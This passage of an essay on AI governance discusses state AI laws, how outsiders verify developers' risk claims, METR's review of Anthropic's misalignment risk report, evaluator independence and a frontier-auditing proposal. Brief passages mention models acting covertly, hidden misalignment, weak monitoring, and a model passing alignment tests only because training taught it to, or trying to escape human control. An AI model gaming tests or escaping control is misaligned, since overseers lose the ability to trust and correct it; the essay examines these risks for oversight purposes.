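California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (TensorFeed, 2026). Those developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also send state authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

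SB 53 includes a partial baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a library or a website, but not a rival's chatbot. In the example above, the comparison with non-AI sources gives 3 instead of 1.2. The exclusion covers only information and provides no method for measuring other kinds of help, such as correcting an attacker's mistakes.

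California's attorney general can sue a developer for making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception probably protects a lab that honestly reports an uplift of 1.2 against a convenient baseline, though clearly not one that invents a test result. The law on carbon credits has the same weakness.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to delay its start and bring it closer to California's law. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Congress could still override both state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have replaced much state law on AI.

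The laws have also influenced how companies describe their own rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to the Californian and European requirements, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions. GovAI notes that lawmakers had drawn on the labs' frameworks when writing the laws. This may be one reason the laws leave the choice of comparison to the labs.

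### Evidence on what outsiders can confirm

Labs seem to report simple test scores fairly accurately. Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported for eight models with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8 per cent and Epoch measured 67 per cent.

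Seven of the eight scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. The average difference was about 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. For a single model, Epoch's test could reliably detect inflation only if it was at least roughly 4 to 6 points. The comparison therefore rules out gross exaggeration on this benchmark, but not a small upward bias.

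It is also a favourable case for self-reporting, because anyone with access to the model can ask it the same questions again. Repeating the questions checks an observable fact, as the repeat pollution measurements in Gujarat did, so it gives little reason to trust a lab's estimate of what attackers would have done without its model.

Many public claims by developers are too vague to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability in 16 documents from 12 developers. Only about 13 of them (21 per cent) could be directly verified from the information released with them, usually because the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described or checkers lacked access to what they needed. The other claims may well be true. Chaudhury designed the scoring system and describes the study as a proof of concept, so the exact share matters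 less than the reasons claims failed. Developers could fix most of these problems by writing more carefully.

Outside testers can produce new evidence as well as check existing claims. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biological tests of an OpenAI model with the company's content filters switched off. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods. On a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have, the model scored 68 per cent, about 9 points more than OpenAI's previous flagship and more than any human expert.

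A press officer could present that score as a modest step or a superhuman ability, depending on the comparison. Neither comparison measures uplift, because the test had no control group. The test's experts judged that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift", but this was an opinion they formed while using the model, like many of the ratings in Anthropic's own trials.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

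In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The report supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Because the conclusion is about absolute risk, Anthropic could not support it by pointing to rivals.

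Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

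As with METR's review of the February report, the reviewers agreed with the conclusion but did not accept that the company had shown it. Their reason for agreeing will also weaken with time. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the capability to do serious harm, every more capable model needs a new argument, and a company used to relying on the old argument may be slow to notice that it needs a new one.

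The review also shows that access to unpublished evidence can change reviewers' conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they could assess the argument but not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but these did not alter their conclusions.

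### Access, independence and the right to publish

Anthropic announced better terms five days before METR published that review. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working from Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

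Anthropic has also given up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

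Giving a reviewer good access does not let readers check the result themselves. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment of research speed, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had begun that work in August, so it is not a clean test of the terms announced in October. But it shows how an outside review can leave readers trusting the reviewer instead of the company.

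SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

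The objection about authority seems the strongest. A bank cannot dismiss its government examiners, but Anthropic can presumably end its arrangement with METR. METR's reviews were blunt even when Anthropic held a veto, which weakens the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Social ties could still influence what reviewers choose to investigate, and a reader would not see that in the finished review.

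A lab that defends a release by comparing itself with rivals has to guess at much of what they are doing. An outside reviewer with access to all of them could check the comparison. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### A proposal for auditing AI companies

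*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system of private auditors with secure access to confidential information. The auditors would check companies' claims about safety and security, and assess whole organisations, including models they use only internally. The auditors' conclusions would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true.

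The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they need more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach this level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

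To protect independence, the proposal would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and require a gap before people move between auditing and industry. Another body would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want an alternative to companies paying their own auditors, but describe this as something to explore urgently. The experiment in Gujarat, where plants could not choose or directly pay their auditors, is good evidence that payment deserves this attention. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason to examine the details but not to dismiss the idea.

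The most useful part of the proposal for counterfactual estimates is that auditors could set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. If a system's uplift is 1.2 under one comparison and 3 under another, an auditor who could choose the comparison would ask for both figures instead of approving whichever one the lab had calculated correctly.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because it learned during training to pass the test. Cotra wants more of the underlying evidence made public so that outsiders can help develop standards. Brundage and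 colleagues think transparency alone cannot be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. Those reasons hardly apply to the baseline, since a company can usually disclose what it compared its model to without revealing how it built the model.
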